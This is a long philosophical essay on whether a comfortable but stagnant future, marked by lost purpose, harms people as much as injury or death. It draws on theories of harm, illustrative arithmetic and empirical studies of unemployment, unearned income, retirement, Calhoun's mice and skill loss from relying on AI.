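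A harder problem for the counterfactual account is that some people would not exist without the thing that seems to harm them. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, describes Jimmy, who has a painful and debilitating condition that he could not have been born without. If his life is still worth living, the condition has not made him worse off, because without it he would not have existed. The same reasoning applies to people born two centuries into a comfortable plateau. Under a different history, their great-grandparents would have met different partners, so these people would almost certainly never have existed. On this account, stagnation therefore counts as harming those who were alive when it began, but it is difficult to say the same of their descendants.

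Cases like Jimmy's lead some philosophers to a non-comparative account of harm. *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* (Gardner, 2014) explains that, on this account, an event harms someone if and only if it causes her to be in a bad state, whatever the alternative was. Seana Shiffrin defended such an account in 1999. She imagined a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island and can only do it by dropping cubes of gold from a plane. One cube breaks an islander's arm. The gold is worth millions, so the islander is better off overall than if the plane had never come, but the falling gold clearly harmed him.

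Shiffrin counts pain, illness and disability among the harms, and suggests that harms all involve a serious conflict between a person's will and what she goes through. The islander's broken arm and the cyclist's leg fit this account. The novelist's idleness doesn't, because she is healthy, comfortable and living as she wants. Shiffrin also distinguishes harms from the absence of "pure benefits", which are goods that neither remove nor prevent a harm. The unwritten novels look like missing pure benefits.

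On Shiffrin's account, some people with stagnant lives are harmed. A man whom machines keep idle against his wishes is in the conflict she describes, and so is someone who is bored and can't find a way out. Shiffrin also thinks of a harmed person as one who endures her life instead of directing it. A contented person whose affairs all run without her resembles this only slightly, because she endorses her life.

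The difference between the two accounts matters for what people owe each other. Many people think the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to benefit. If they are right, someone could agree that the novelist lost more than the cyclist did and still think it more urgent to prevent the crash. But the relative strength of these duties doesn't settle which woman's life went worse.

The non-comparative account also has trouble explaining why death is a harm. A man who dies painlessly at forty doesn't end up in a bad state, since he isn't in any state. A defender of Shiffrin's version can reply that death overrides nearly everything the man wanted. That seems a good reply, and it would count his death as a harm without also counting the novelist's idleness as one.

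### What death takes away

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues that if death is bad for the person who dies, it is bad because of what it takes from him, a view philosophers call the deprivation account. People do not object to the state of being dead itself, and Nagel points out that almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now, then dying twenty years later without waking. On this account, stagnation is bad in the same way as death, though it takes away only part of what the rest of a life would have contained.

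Nagel argues that something can be bad for a person who doesn't mind it. He gives the example of a man who never finds out that his friends betray him behind his back. According to an old objection, nothing bad has happened to this man because he doesn't mind. Nagel thinks that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because it was already bad to be betrayed. He also mentions a man who cheerfully wastes his life looking for a way to communicate with asparagus plants.

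Nagel's main example is even closer to comfortable stagnation. An intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian meets his remaining wants, so he has no cares. Nagel says most people would regard this as a severe misfortune for the man himself, and describes it as a deprivation "whose severity approaches that of death". A real infant in the same condition isn't unfortunate, so we can see the adult's misfortune only by looking at who he was and who he could have been by now.

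If Nagel is right about this man, contentment does not cancel a loss, but it doesn't follow that lost purpose is nearly as bad as death. The injured man can no longer follow a conversation, remember his wife's jokes or decide where to live. The novelist can still do all of these, though she has given up one large part of her life.

Nagel also gives a reason to rate her remaining years fairly highly. He writes that if we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". He counts perception, desire, activity and thought among the great goods of life, even when they bring misery. The novelist has plenty of perception and desire, and some activity and thought. So on Nagel's view her idle years are worth something, and she would have lost more by dying than she did by being idle.

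The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Nagel, for whom death is an evil whenever it comes, with Bernard Williams, who thought that an early death is a misfortune but that it is good that we are not immortal. Williams separated wants that depend on being alive anyway, such as wanting a decent dinner tonight, from categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a daughter grow up, which give a person a reason to go on living. On his view, death is much less bad for someone who has lost all her categorical desires. Loss of purpose would then come close to death in one respect, since it removes her own reasons for staying alive. But the loss would have to be very thorough, because an idle woman who wants to see her daughter grow up still has such a reason.

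Nagel worries about which missed possibilities count as misfortunes. He says blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and would not be one for a man if all humans were naturally blind. By the same reasoning, a life without purpose might be no misfortune where nobody has ever had one. But Nagel is not satisfied with appeals to what is normal. If we were all bound to die after six months of agony, the agony would be no less unpleasant, and he sees no reason why a deprivation should be different. A person born into a plateau also differs from the mole because she has the ability she isn't using.

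### Eighty years in numbers

To see how large the loss of purpose would have to be to match injury or death, we can score each year of a full and active life as 1 and assume that a full life lasts eighty years. A lasting injury lowers each later year to 0.8. We chose this figure for illustration, not as an estimate of how well injured people live, and a very painful injury would deserve a much lower score. An idle but pleasant year scores *w*, which is unknown.

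If each misfortune happens at age 40, the injured person scores 40 + (40 × 0.8) = 72, the person who dies scores 40, and the person who becomes idle scores 40 + 40*w*.

| What happens at forty | Lifetime score | Loss compared with a full life |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; a full life continues | 80 | 0 |
| Idleness, *w* = 0.9 | 76 | 4 |
| Injury | 72 | 8 |
| Idleness, *w* = 0.8 | 72 | 8 |
| Idleness, *w* = 0.5 | 60 | 20 |
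| Idleness, *w* = 0.1 | 44 | 36 |
| Death | 40 | 40 |
| Idleness, *w* = −0.1 | 36 | 44 |

Idleness is worse than the injury whenever *w* is below 0.8, which only requires that purpose account for more than a fifth of what makes a full year good. Idleness is worse than death at forty only if *w* is below zero, meaning that an idle year is worth less than no year at all. That is very hard to believe of years that contain good health, friends and enjoyment.

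Whether idleness or injury is worse depends a good deal on how long the idleness lasts. Suppose one woman idles from twenty-five to thirty-five and then returns to a full life, while another loses the use of her legs at twenty-five. If an idle year is worth a fraction *w* of a full year, the first woman loses the equivalent of 10 × (1 − *w*) full years, which is at most 10. The second loses 55 × 0.2, or 11, so on these numbers the injury is worse. Permanent idleness from forty, however, is a greater loss than this injury if *w* is below about 0.73.

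The answer also depends on when the death comes. A man who lives fully and dies at seventy instead of eighty loses ten good years. If he instead lives to eighty but is idle from forty, he loses more than that if an idle year is worth less than three-quarters of a full one (*w* < 0.75). So on fairly modest assumptions, lost purpose can be worse than a late death.

Health economists use much the same arithmetic when they calculate quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as a fraction of a healthy one. One of their methods suggests a way to estimate *w*. We could ask a forty-year-old how many of her remaining forty years she would give up to keep her projects for the rest. If she would give up ten, then thirty years with her projects are worth forty idle ones to her, and *w* is 0.75. But her answer will depend on when we ask. An ambitious woman might give up ten years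 at forty, but after two decades of pleasant idleness she might not give up a week. Her answer at sixty would put *w* close to 1, though if her contentment reflects wants that have shrunk, her earlier answer may be the better guide.

### A life that trails off

David Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, rejects the assumption used in the arithmetic so far, that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its years. He thinks most people would judge a life that improves to be better than one that declines, even if the totals are the same.

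His explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. A politician who has struggled for years out of power may finally win an election, or he may win the lottery and retire early. Both could make him equally well off from day to day, but the election victory would vindicate his struggles, while the lottery win would make them superfluous. In another of his examples, ten unhappy years of marriage are followed either by happiness in the same marriage, as the relationship matures, or by divorce and a happy second marriage. The bad years are just as bad in both lives, but in the first the later happiness redeems them.

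On this view, a person could be worse off idle than dead even if every idle year was pleasant. Suppose the novelist had spent fifteen years preparing to write one great book and then gave it up, wasting those years of effort. If *s* is the amount by which this bad turn in her story lowers the value of her life, that value is 40 + 40*w* − *s*, which is lower than the value of a life ending at forty when *s* is greater than 40*w*. With *w* at 0.5, the loss would have to be worth more than twenty full years. If death at forty would also have left the book unfinished, *s* includes only the extra damage that idleness does to the story.

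Velleman would object to *s* because he thinks that no formula can compute the value of a life from amounts of momentary well-being, and that more good moments may not be able to make up for some bad turns in a life's story. He therefore thinks that deciding when to die is more like deciding how to end a story than like cashing in chips, and that a person may reasonably be willing to die with some good months still ahead of her. On this view, someone could reasonably prefer death to a long comfortable decline, but that doesn't make the preference right in the novelist's case.

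Forty comfortable years can also be a good ending to a life. Velleman's own example of an improving life ends with a peaceful retirement, and someone who worked hard until forty might see the next forty years as her reward. A person who never began anything has no story for idleness to spoil, but for someone who did, those years can complete the story or spoil it, depending on what she was trying to do.

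Philosophers disagree about whether the shape of a life matters in itself. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, finds the idea plausible but asks what explains it. *When the Shape of a Life Matters* (2015) criticises an argument that shape can be good or bad for a person without being so at any particular time. If a life's shape harms someone at particular times, *w* may already include that harm, and subtracting *s* would count it twice. Richard Kraut, in a later chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, holds that the story of a life counts only when it affects the person's experience. On his view, the abandoned book makes the novelist's life worse only if it troubles her, as when she lies awake thinking about it.

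### Could no amount of comfort be enough?

On another view, lost purpose is very bad because no amount of comfort can make up for it. This view gives achievement and understanding what philosophers call lexical priority over comfort, meaning that any amount of them is better than any amount of comfort. The term comes from the way a dictionary puts every word beginning with "a" before every word beginning with "b". Kraut defends a similar view, that one order of value is incommensurably superior to another.

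Much of the appeal of lexical priority comes from a thought experiment in which a soul chooses between a human life and an oyster's. In the original version, from *Haydn and the Oyster* (Crisp, 1997), the human is the composer Joseph Haydn, who writes wonderful music, is cheerful and popular, and dies at seventy-seven. The oyster feels only a mild pleasure, like that of someone floating very drunk in a warm bath. Lexical priority would explain why so many people refuse the oyster's life, however long it lasts.

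A series of small steps makes the explanation look much less secure. Haydn lived for seventy-seven years. Exchanging his life for one that is 10 per cent longer but 5 per cent less rich throughout, with slightly duller music and slightly weaker friendships, seems a fair trade. If 10 per cent seems too little, the second life could be twice as long. A third life is then 5 per cent less rich and 10 per cent longer than the second, and the series continues in the same way. If Haydn's life contains 1,000 units of well-being a year, then after 135 steps a year contains just under one unit, about as much as the oyster's, and the life lasts roughly 30 million years. If each life is better than the one before it, and therefore better than all the earlier ones, then 30 million years as an oyster are better than Haydn's seventy-seven.

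A believer in lexical priority has to reject one of the steps. She could say that at some point the last trace of understanding disappears, and that no extra length of life can make up for losing it. But a life with a faint trace of understanding is almost the same as a life with none, so it is hard to see why a short stretch of the first should be better than any length of the second.

She could instead deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next. She would then prefer each life to the one before it, but still prefer Haydn's to the last. Someone could therefore lead her from Haydn's life to one she likes less by offering to swap each life for the next, and she would welcome every swap.

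It is more plausible that the value of very simple pleasures has an upper limit. If the oyster's first thousand years are worth 1,000 units, the next thousand 500, and so on by halves, its life never reaches 2,000 units, however long it lasts, while Haydn's life is worth 77,000. On this view, steps late in the series are small losses, and no life has to be suddenly far better than the next. We can therefore still choose Haydn's life while accepting that comfort and achievement trade off against each other.

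Even lexical priority would not make idleness worse than death at forty. The novelist who idles until eighty and the man who dies at forty have each had forty full years, so they are equal on the higher goods, and her comfort makes her life the better one. But if he died at forty-one, his one more active year would outrank her forty years of comfort. On the strictest version of the theory, so would one more day of writing. Few people would accept that ranking. It also assumes that an idle life contains none of the higher goods, which isn't true of a woman who reads, talks with friends and listens to Haydn.

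### What people report

Psychologists and economists have measured how satisfied people are before and after they lose a job or become disabled. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) draws on 15 years of data from more than 24,000 people in Germany. When people became unemployed, their reported life satisfaction fell sharply, by about half a point on a ten-point scale according to one later summary. It then partly recovered, but on average it did not return to its old level, even after they found work again.

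Richard Lucas used the same method in 2007 to study disability. In a German survey of 39,987 people, 679 became disabled, and Lucas had data on them from about seven years before to seven years after. In a British survey of 27,406 people, 272 became disabled, and his data covered about three and a half years before and five years after. In both groups, satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average), depending on the survey and the severity of the disability, and it recovered little afterwards. Lucas remarks elsewhere that a one-point rise would take an average person past 74 per cent of people, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The average fall after unemployment, half a point, was therefore about 0.3 standard deviations, somewhat smaller than the smallest fall after disability.

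How much people recover is less certain than how much their life satisfaction falls. The economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee applied a different statistical model to British data and estimated that people recovered about half of the loss after a moderate disability and about 30 per cent after a severe one. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used twenty waves of German data and found little sign that men adapt to unemployment. A smaller study, *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* (2020), followed 355 people of the same age in East Germany. By 2016 only 2 per cent of them were unemployed, but those with a history of unemployment were still less satisfied than those without one.

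Some of that gap may have existed beforehand. As *Job displacement and subjective well-being* (2018) points out, less satisfied people may be more likely to lose their jobs. Researchers can account for this by using surveys that follow the same people from before the job loss, and some also limit their analysis to workers whose companies closed.

These findings may overstate the harm of a life without purpose. An unemployed person has usually lost income as well as work, didn't choose to stop, and lives among people who expect him to have a job. A comfortable idler has none of these problems, and two further German studies suggest that they account for much of the harm from unemployment.

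For *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues asked employed and unemployed people to go back over a day activity by activity and report how they had felt. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and enjoyed similar activities less. But when the researchers weighted each activity by how long it lasted, the average feeling over the day did not differ between the groups, because the unemployed could spend the working day on things more pleasant than work. A hedonist could take this as evidence that an idle year is worth about as much as a busy one. Velleman, who thinks a person has separate interests in good moments and in a good life, would expect life satisfaction and average feeling to differ in this way.

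*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that unemployed people become noticeably more satisfied with their lives when they retire, though their days may change very little because they had no job before either. According to the press coverage in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), their satisfaction rises by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly twice what newlyweds gain, while people who retire from a job gain nothing on average. The same economists report in VoxEU that retirement brings satisfaction back to its level before the last spell of unemployment. They explain the rise by saying that society expects people of working age to have a job but doesn't expect it of pensioners.

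If that is right, most of the lasting unhappiness comes from failing to do what others expect. In a comfortable, stagnant society nobody would expect anyone to work, so the same idleness might hardly reduce satisfaction. Its people would be more like the retired than the unemployed, although most retired people have a working life behind them and many still have projects.

Even a very high score from people on a plateau would be hard to interpret. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* (2021) reports evidence that people change what the numbers mean to them as their lives change, so someone can keep answering 8 out of 10 while their satisfaction rises or falls. Of 1,127 people whose own plots of the past ten years showed a change of more than one point, only 147 met even a loose definition of having returned to their starting point. Someone whose ancestors gave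 up ambition two centuries ago can only rate her life against the lives she knows, so we could not tell from an honest 9 whether *w* is 0.9 or 0.3.

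## Does comfort make people passive, and do they recover?

Satisfaction scores don't measure whether a comfortable person has stopped striving, so we have to look at what she does. For example, a violinist might inherit enough money to stop giving lessons. Ten years later, she may have lost the skill to play pieces she once knew. She may still be able to play them but rarely make the effort to practise. Or she may have lost the desire to play at all. Practice might restore her skill, and a concert date might restore her effort, but without desire she has no reason to book a concert.

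The available evidence is indirect, because nobody can make a society comfortable for a century as an experiment. It comes from people who received money without working for it, people who lost their jobs, pensioners, mice, and people who let software do some of their thinking.

### Money without work

The non-profit OpenResearch set up the first large modern American trial of a guaranteed income, a regular payment without conditions. The trial randomly assigned 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023, and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month for comparison. Participants were between 21 and 40 when they joined. Their average household income before the trial was about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by roughly 40 per cent. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024)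 compared the two groups using surveys, state employment records and diaries that participants kept on their phones.

| Outcome | People on $1,000 a month, compared with people on $50 |
|---|---|
| Share in work | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Hours worked per week | 1.3 fewer |
| Own income, leaving out the payments | About $1,800 a year lower |
| Average spell without a job | 0.8 months longer (7.8 months in the comparison group) |
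| Interest in starting a business | Higher |
| Actually starting a business | No clear difference |
| Completing a degree | No clear difference |
| Reported well-being | Higher in the first year, then no clear difference |

The estimated fall in the share of people in work is uncertain. The team's first estimate, in OpenResearch's *NBER Working Paper*, was 2.0 percentage points. Vivalt and colleagues revised it to 3.9 in September 2025 and to 4.1 in January 2026. Survey answers alone give 2.3 points, and state records alone give 6.6. The state records leave out much contract and gig work, which may explain some of the gap. All of the estimates show a fall.

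People on the larger payment worked about 11 minutes less a day. They spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. This is a modest loss of effort, at least in paid work, but there is no sign of lost desire. People on the larger payment became more interested in starting a business, although they were not noticeably more likely to start one.

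Paid work is also an imperfect measure of striving. A man who drops a warehouse shift to rehearse with his band may be striving more, though he might well record the rehearsal in his diary as leisure.

The gap in work between the groups widened during the trial, which could mean that recipients were gradually withdrawing from work. It seemed to narrow towards the end, as recipients took more steps to find a job. After the payments stopped, the gap in the state records was smaller and no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could explain it. The estimate was still fairly large, though, so recipients probably recovered somewhat but may not have recovered fully.

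A longer follow-up should help show whether the effects fade, persist or grow. Bartik, Broockman and colleagues will compare the two groups from the end of the payments to March 2026. Their plan, *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, appeared in July 2026 on the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record the design of their trials.

Even a full recovery would be weak evidence about a comfortable plateau. Recipients who went back to work had a strong reason to, having just lost $1,000 a month. On a plateau the comfort continues, so people would have to take up difficult things again without needing to. We can also learn little from the trial about people who are already comfortable. For a household on $29,900, an extra $12,000 a year mostly relieves hardship, and few people could live on the payment alone.

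Smaller programmes had similar results. Vivalt and colleagues mention Baby's First Years, which gave low-income American mothers $333 a month for six years, and whose evaluators found no effect on the mothers' employment. Landry's *Guaranteed Income Pilot Report* (2024) reviewed American pilots lasting between nine months and three years, and found little evidence that recipients set up valuable new businesses or went back to school. These pilots give no more support to the hope that money will make people ambitious than to the fear that it will make everyone idle.

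Lottery winners are a better guide to permanent comfort, because most of them can keep the money for good. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) used a 2016 survey of Swedish players, 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared players who had the same chance of winning a given prize but won different amounts, so the difference in their winnings was due to luck alone. From 3,362 responses, they estimated that each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, with no sign of the gain fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could have been zero.

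These results show how winners feel, but a winner could be satisfied because she had given up striving or because she could finally afford to paint. Cesarini and other economists had already studied Swedish lottery players' earnings in a 2017 paper. They found that winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1 per cent of the prize, and that the fall was immediate and lasting. A $100,000 prize would therefore reduce earnings by about $1,100 a year, or roughly 3 per cent for the players in the well-being survey, who had earned about $35,000 on average in the year before the draw.

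This loss of effort is small, but it doesn't reverse, and it isn't obvious that it should. Someone who is permanently richer may sensibly choose to work a little less for the rest of her life. The survey also includes very few people rich enough to give up work entirely, with only eight responses from winners of more than $1 million.

### Losing work and income together

In the Austrian village of Marienthal, people became far more passive than anyone in the income trial. Its textile factory closed in stages in 1929 and 1930, and about three-quarters of the village's 478 families came to depend on relief. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the villagers in the winter of 1931 to 1932. The team visited families, asked people to write down how they spent the day, and timed them walking along the main street.

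*Marienthal* (1933) describes villagers who had unlimited free time but did less with it than before. They borrowed about half as many library books in 1931 as in 1929, although the library had stopped charging for loans. Men walked slowly, stopped often, and could hardly say how they had spent the morning.

The researchers called the most common attitude "resigned". Resigned families kept an orderly home and looked after their children, but they made no plans and had cut their wants down to necessities. They still had some sense of well-being. This is probably the closest thing in the evidence to a loss of desire, and it fits Elster's account of people who stop wanting what they cannot have.

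Comfort is an unlikely cause, however, because these families were very poor. The families the team called "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month for each adult, the resigned families had 30, and the apathetic ones had 19. If comfort caused apathy, we would expect the opposite order. Poverty may have made people apathetic, or apathetic people may have brought in less money, and a single winter's fieldwork cannot distinguish between these explanations.

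Jahoda later argued that a job gives people more than wages, including a timetable, regular contact with others and a share in a common purpose. People in a rich society without jobs could lose all of these, but they could also find them in choirs, football clubs and churches. The income trial offers some reassurance, since recipients could still work after getting the money, and most of those who had jobs seem to have kept them.

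The researchers left Marienthal while the factory was still shut, so their book does not record whether the villagers recovered when work returned. A much later experiment in the same place provides some evidence. In October 2020, the regional employment service began offering a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. In *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner (2022) compared about sixty people, some randomly chosen to start work a few months before the rest. Those who had started reported more structured days, more social contact and a stronger sense of common purpose, but their physical health had not changed.

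Much of the passivity that comes with unemployment seems to lift quickly once people have work again. That is encouraging about individuals, though the sample was small and the comparison covered only a few months. Satisfaction recovers less fully, according to German surveys of people who had found new jobs. The residents of Gramatneusiedl recovered because somebody outside their situation organised jobs for them. If everyone on a plateau were passive, it is less clear who would organise the jobs.

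### Retirement and memory

In *Mental Retirement* (2010), Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis asked whether retirement damages the mind. They compared people aged 60 to 64 in the United States, England and eleven countries of continental Europe. Each person heard ten words and repeated as many as possible, immediately and again a few minutes later. The average score was lower in countries where more people of this age had stopped working.

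This could happen because people with failing memories retire early. To address this, Rohwedder and Willis used differences in national pension rules, because a country's pension age affects when people retire. They assumed it had no other connection with how well people remember words. On that assumption, they concluded that early retirement causes a substantial decline in memory.

In 2013 Paul Bingley and Alessandro Martinello challenged the assumption, pointing out that pension ages are correlated with schooling across these countries, and that people with more schooling do better on memory tests. When they allowed for schooling, the estimated harm shrank but did not disappear. In 2012 Norma Coe and colleagues had instead used the early-retirement offers that some American employers make to estimate the effect of retiring. They found no clear harm to white-collar workers who retired, and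 some sign that manual workers benefited.

The difference between the two kinds of worker makes sense if memory depends on how much people use it. An accountant who retires to watch television loses a lot of mental exercise, while a packer who retires and takes up chess gains some. If that is right, comfort would weaken people's memories only when they also stopped doing anything mentally demanding.

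None of these studies tested people who had gone back to work, so they don't show whether the decline reverses. Word-list tests also measure only ability, so someone who remembers two fewer words than she did at sixty may still want to learn Italian as much as ever.

### Calhoun's mice

People who think comfort destroys societies often cite a colony of mice. Calhoun's *Death Squared* (1973) is the original account of the experiment, which he called Universe 25. He put four pairs of mice in an enclosure with nesting material, no predators, and all the food and water they could use. The population grew to about 2,200, then stopped breeding successfully and died out.

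According to the magazine Distillations, by the twenty-first month newborn mice rarely survived more than a few days, and births soon stopped. Some of the older mice hid from the rest, while others groomed themselves all day. The Scientist reports that 122 mice were left in June 1972 and none by the spring of 1973. The groomers can look like the idle rich, and Calhoun himself encouraged comparisons with human society.

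But the mice were also extremely crowded. *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling* describes the enclosure as a square with sides of 2.57 metres and walls too high for the mice to escape. At the peak, that works out to about 330 mice per square metre of floor, although they could also climb partway up the walls. There was enough food for about 9,500 mice, so they never came close to running out.

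Calhoun was studying overcrowding, and his colony had plenty of food but very little room, so its collapse cannot show that abundance did the damage. The mice could not get away from each other, whereas people on a comfortable plateau would presumably have privacy. People can also notice that something is going wrong and build more living space.

Calhoun's colleague Halsey Marsden tested whether the mice could recover by moving small groups from the declining colony into new, almost empty enclosures. They still failed to form a normal society or breed normally. The damage lasted after the crowding had ended, perhaps because many of the mice had grown up without learning how to court a mate or raise young. This is a reason to take seriously the idea that a generation can miss something it needs to learn, but any conclusion about people would require human evidence.

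### When software does the thinking

Software can take over tasks that people used to do themselves, whether or not those people are rich. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls growing dependence on AI for mental tasks that people once performed "enfeeblement". It lists separately the danger that people will be safe and well off but lose their sense of purpose because machines do everything better. A person can lose a skill, such as navigating without a phone, and still have ambitious plans, or keep the skill and lose the motivation to use it. Most of the direct evidence concerns enfeeblement.

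In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) report a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, another with a version that gave hints prepared with teachers' help, and the rest with only their books and notes. During practice, the pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent better than those with books, and the pupils with the hints scored 127 per cent better. Then everyone took an exam without any help. The pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent worse than those who had used books, while the pupils who had used the hints did about as well as those who had used books.

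These pupils never acquired the skill, so it would be a little misleading to say they lost it. The ordinary chatbot let them get answers without working through the problems. The exam followed soon after the practice, so the trial does not show whether they caught up later. The results for the group with hints suggest that the harm depends on the kind of help, so a plateau would be quite different if its machines taught people instead of just giving them answers.

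A newer trial found much the same with adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they did not know. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent in a quiz straight after the tasks, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked by hand. Again, nobody tested the programmers later.

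The best-known evidence on people who already have a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They looked only at examinations done without the system. The doctors, who had long experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after, a fall of about a fifth.

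The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients or the number of examinations each doctor had to do in a day. It also cannot separate skill from effort. The doctors may have become worse at recognising adenomas, or they may have kept that skill but got used to the machine's help and searched less carefully when it was off. Careless searching might end within a week of someone pointing it out, whereas a lost skill might take months of practice to restore. Switching the system off for good and measuring again could have shown which it was, but the study did not do this.

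In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that he could relearn a forgotten list of syllables faster than he had first learned it. If the same is true of other skills, the Polish doctors should recover more easily than the Turkish pupils, who would be learning their mathematics for the first time. This is a guess, because performing a colonoscopy is very different from remembering a list of syllables.

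Some people also hand over decisions about their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation might lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

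One pattern in the data looks much like lost effort. Some users asked the assistant to write every message they sent to a romantic partner, over fifty or a hundred exchanges, and apparently sent its wording with little or no change. They kept returning for the next instruction and did not seem to get better at writing for themselves. A few users who had sent such messages regretted it, saying the words were not theirs. Their regret is a hopeful sign because it means they still want to speak for themselves.

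But users rated these conversations more favorably than average, so dissatisfaction may not be enough to stop people from having them. Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why, and different kinds of people may now be sending feedback.

The researchers studied single conversations rather than following people over time, so they could not tell whether users later took back control. They also did not set out to measure lost skill. By their definition, a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has satellite navigation is not disempowered, as long as she can still see the world accurately and act on her values. A perfectionist might disagree, because the ability had value for her in itself, even if she no longer used it.

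People who use chatbots every day often say they feel more able to shape their lives, rather than more passive. This was the most common experience in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google and the research firm Gemic. The researchers interviewed and observed 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. A German flight attendant said AI had helped her make music as a DJ. A woman in Singapore who worked in budgeting said it saved her enough time to take two-hour lunches with her colleagues.

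Many of the same people worried about what they might be losing. An American user who was afraid of "getting dumb" caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head. Beacock and colleagues did not test anyone's abilities, so we can't say whether he had reason to worry. People's sense of being more capable may be just as unreliable, since the Turkish pupils who did worse in the exam did not think they had learned any less. But the interviews do count against the idea that convenience quickly makes people want less, since the flight attendant wanted to make music and the worried man wanted to stay sharp.

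### Several generations of comfort

The evidence is strongest for lost skill, but it covers only particular tasks that people have stopped practising or never learned. Unearned money seems to reduce effort, but only by a few per cent in the income trial and the lottery studies. The evidence for lost desire is much weaker. The closest example is the resigned families of Marienthal, but they were poor and had lost something they wanted. Both the income trial and the chatbot interviews include comfortable or newly relieved people who seem to have become more ambitious.

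Recovery is harder to judge. The unemployed of Gramatneusiedl became active again when they had jobs, and the trial's recipients appear to have moved back towards work when the money stopped. In both cases someone else changed their circumstances. We have hardly any evidence about people who become active again on their own while remaining comfortable, although everyday life has plenty of examples, such as a bored heir who goes to medical school at thirty.

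None of these studies covers a whole society. The recipients and lottery winners lived among people who still worked, admired success and asked them what they did, which probably kept some of them active. If everybody were comfortable, that pressure might disappear, and a 3 per cent fall in one person's earnings might not predict what would happen. People might instead compete harder over sport, art or reputation once they no longer had to compete for a living.

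Alaska is a partial exception, because it has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce total employment, though more people worked part-time. But the payment was only $1,606 in 2019, as Vivalt and colleagues note, which is too little to live on.

The difference in time scale is even larger. The Swedish survey followed winners for at most 22 years, less than one generation, while a 300-year plateau would last about twelve generations. The people in these studies also grew up expecting to work, and developed their skills and ambitions before they got the money or the software. A child born in the second century of a plateau would have no old skill to relearn and no earlier ambition to return to, so we can learn very little about her from evidence that adults can recover theirs.

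## When is a bad future irrecoverable?

A child born in the second century of a comfortable plateau may live and die without wanting anything different, but her society can still recover if someone in a later generation starts to develop it again. Calling a plateau irrecoverable is therefore a claim about every future generation. Nobody living in the plateau can check that claim, because after 150 years a plateau that will end at year 300 looks the same as one that will never end.

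Philosophers have proposed several definitions of an irrecoverable future, mostly with tyranny or collapse in mind. The definitions disagree about comfort.

### Stagnation and flawed success

Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets that far.
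- Flawed realization: humanity does get that far, but the result is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good.

Permanent stagnation can take three forms. Civilisation may collapse and never recover, it may collapse and recover repeatedly, or its progress may plateau, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity.

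The never-ending plateau clearly counts as plateauing if its technology stays that low. The 300-year plateau doesn't count as permanent stagnation if the society later reaches maturity. Bostrom would hardly regard it as a setback, since he calls even a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the time humanity could have to use the resources of space.

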